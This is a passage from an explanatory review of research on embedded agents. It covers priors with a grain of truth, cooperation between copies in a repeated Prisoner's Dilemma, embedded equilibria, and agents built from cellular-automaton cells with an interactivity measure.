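- *Grain of truth*: the probability it gives to any history is at least some fixed fraction of the true probability. "True" here refers to the universe that consists of the real environment and the agent's own policy.

If both hold, the agent's predictions about its percepts and its own actions converge to the truth. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an ideal Bayesian that knew its own source code would already know its action, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. An embedded Bayesian agent instead learns its policy by observing what it does.

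The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the agent's policy depends on its prior, so changing the prior also changes the universe that the prior must cover. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with reflective oracles, and also with a new universal predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can use. They prove that such a predictor exists mathematically, but no one could run it.

An agent's prior is *decoupled* if its beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment. Its actions then give it no evidence about the environment, and its best response is the same as an ordinary Bayesian agent's. If the prior is coupled, an action can be evidence about other agents that work in a similar way. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple universes leads to coupling, because one description covers two identical agents and is about half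 as long as the descriptions of two different agents of similar complexity.

However, that comparison is between individual universes. Many more universes contain a different agent instead of a copy, and together they may outweigh the ones with copies. How strongly an agent should suspect that it has met a copy therefore still depends on a substantive choice of prior.

### Copies that have to find each other out

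A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how strongly an agent must suspect that the other player shares its policy before it cooperates. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Both players are embedded Bayesian agents with the same prior, but neither knows this. Each initially assigns probability α to the other following exactly the same policy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. The players care only about the current round, so later rounds give them no reason to cooperate.

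Suppose both players have defected for *k* rounds. Let *m* be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects in all of those rounds, and let β be a player's current probability that the other is a copy.

1. If the other is a copy, only one policy has to fit the history, which has probability *m*. If the other is independent, two policies have to fit it, which has probability *m*². Bayes' rule gives β = α / (α + (1 − α)*m*).
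2. Let *q* be the probability that an independent player now cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2β + 2(1 − β)*q*, because a copy would cooperate as well.
3. Defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − β)*q*, because a copy would defect as well.
4. The difference is 2β − 1, so the player cooperates if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. This requires α > *m* / (1 + *m*).

At the start, *m* is 1, so a player cooperates immediately only if α is above one half. As *m* falls over the rounds, a smaller α is enough. For example, if the prior gives 5 percent of its weight to policies that defect forever against a defector, *m* approaches 0.05, and any α above about 0.048 eventually leads to cooperation. The players reason identically, so they switch in the same round and cooperate from then on. With a smaller α, they defect forever.

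Unlike FairBot, these agents can cooperate without reading source code or proving theorems about it, but they lack FairBot's protection against defectors. If one of them meets DefectBot, it first sees the same run of mutual defection that a copy would have produced. At some point it cooperates and gets 0, while DefectBot gets 3. The mismatch proves that DefectBot isn't a copy, so the agent defects from then on. It ends up with 1 less than if it had always defected.

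The result also depends on the choice of EDT. Meulemans and colleagues choose it partly because it allows this kind of cooperation, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent causal interventions. But an EDT agent that believes petting kittens is a sign of a parasite may also avoid petting them.

An agent's true universe combines its policy with an environment that responds to the history. In the same environment, agents with the same policy have the same expected reward, even when their beliefs differ. An opponent that reads their source code could still treat them differently, but the model would represent this as two different environments.

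### Equilibria that depend on untaken actions

Game theorists usually predict that players will reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing only their own policy. This assumes that the other players' policies would stay the same, which an embedded Bayesian agent may not believe. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, which has two conditions:

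1. Each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs.
2. Each agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities of the histories that the agents produce.

Embedded Bayesian agents in a repeated game provably come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if they have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. If each agent believes that the others' actions are independent of its own, the equilibrium produces the same behaviour as some Nash equilibrium.

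Mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma can also be a subjective embedded equilibrium. A player who is certain that both players will cooperate can't condition on its own defection, because that has probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore start from beliefs in which both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, and let ε shrink to zero. However small ε is, the player believes that if it defects, the other will too, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2.

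But one could instead assign probability ε to the outcome in which only this player defects. In the limit, the player would still be certain that both cooperate, but defecting would now be worth 3, so cooperating would no longer be its best response. The players' observations can't distinguish the two sets of beliefs, because neither player ever defects. The five-and-ten problem has the same difficulty, because the agent's actual behaviour doesn't determine what it should expect from the action it doesn't take.

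A second concept, the *embedded equilibrium*, settles this by assumption. All players share a distribution over the universes that are possible given how they are related, for instance by family or by being built from the same model. A player uses this distribution to predict the result of an action it never takes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let *x* be the probability under this distribution that the other player cooperates if this one defects. Defecting is then worth 1 + 2*x*, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if *x* is at most one half.

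Outside simple repeated games, agents may not observe everything the others do, or know what reward an untaken action would have brought. An ordinary Bayesian agent may then believe that any departure from its policy would be disastrous, and never find out that it is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues show that embedded agents in this setting also approach a subjective equilibrium, but again their beliefs only need to be right about what actually happens.

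### An agent made of cells

The universes of Meulemans and colleagues contain an agent only as a pattern of probabilities for its actions. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) embeds the agent's whole computation, but keeps enough structure to say when the agent has a policy. Its environment can simulate any algorithm, and every part of the environment changes according to the same local rule. An example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

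An agent in such an environment is a finite group of cells. Some receive inputs, some hold the agent's internal state, and others produce outputs. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect the internal state over some fixed number of steps, the usual division between agent and environment applies. The agent then follows a policy with memory in an environment it only partly observes.

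Within that division, agents with the same policy receive the same inputs, including any reward, from the same environment. This can fail if outside events reach the internal cells by another route, or if the environment responds to those cells directly. So for an agent made of the same material as its world, the division has to be checked, whereas AIXI's model assumes it.

Unlike AIXI, the agent also has limited capacity. It has finitely many internal cells, so it can't produce some patterns of behaviour. Lewandowski and colleagues use this to study agents that must keep learning because they are too small to learn everything. They propose a goal called *interactivity*, which is high if an agent's future behaviour is complex on its own but much simpler given its past. More precisely, it is the length of the shortest program that outputs the future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest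 program that does so with the past behaviour as input.

By this definition, two agents with the same inputs and outputs in the same environment have the same interactivity. But no program can compute the shortest length in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use the agent's own prediction errors instead. They compare the errors the agent makes while it keeps learning with those it would make if it stopped. In their experiments, agents that observed only their own actions kept a high score when their policies were deep linear networks, but their scores collapsed when the policies were standard nonlinear networks.

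The practical score depends on both how an agent predicts and what it does. Suppose two agents produce the same sequence of actions, but one already predicts the sequence perfectly and the other is still learning to. The first scores zero because it has no errors left to reduce by learning, while the second can score more.
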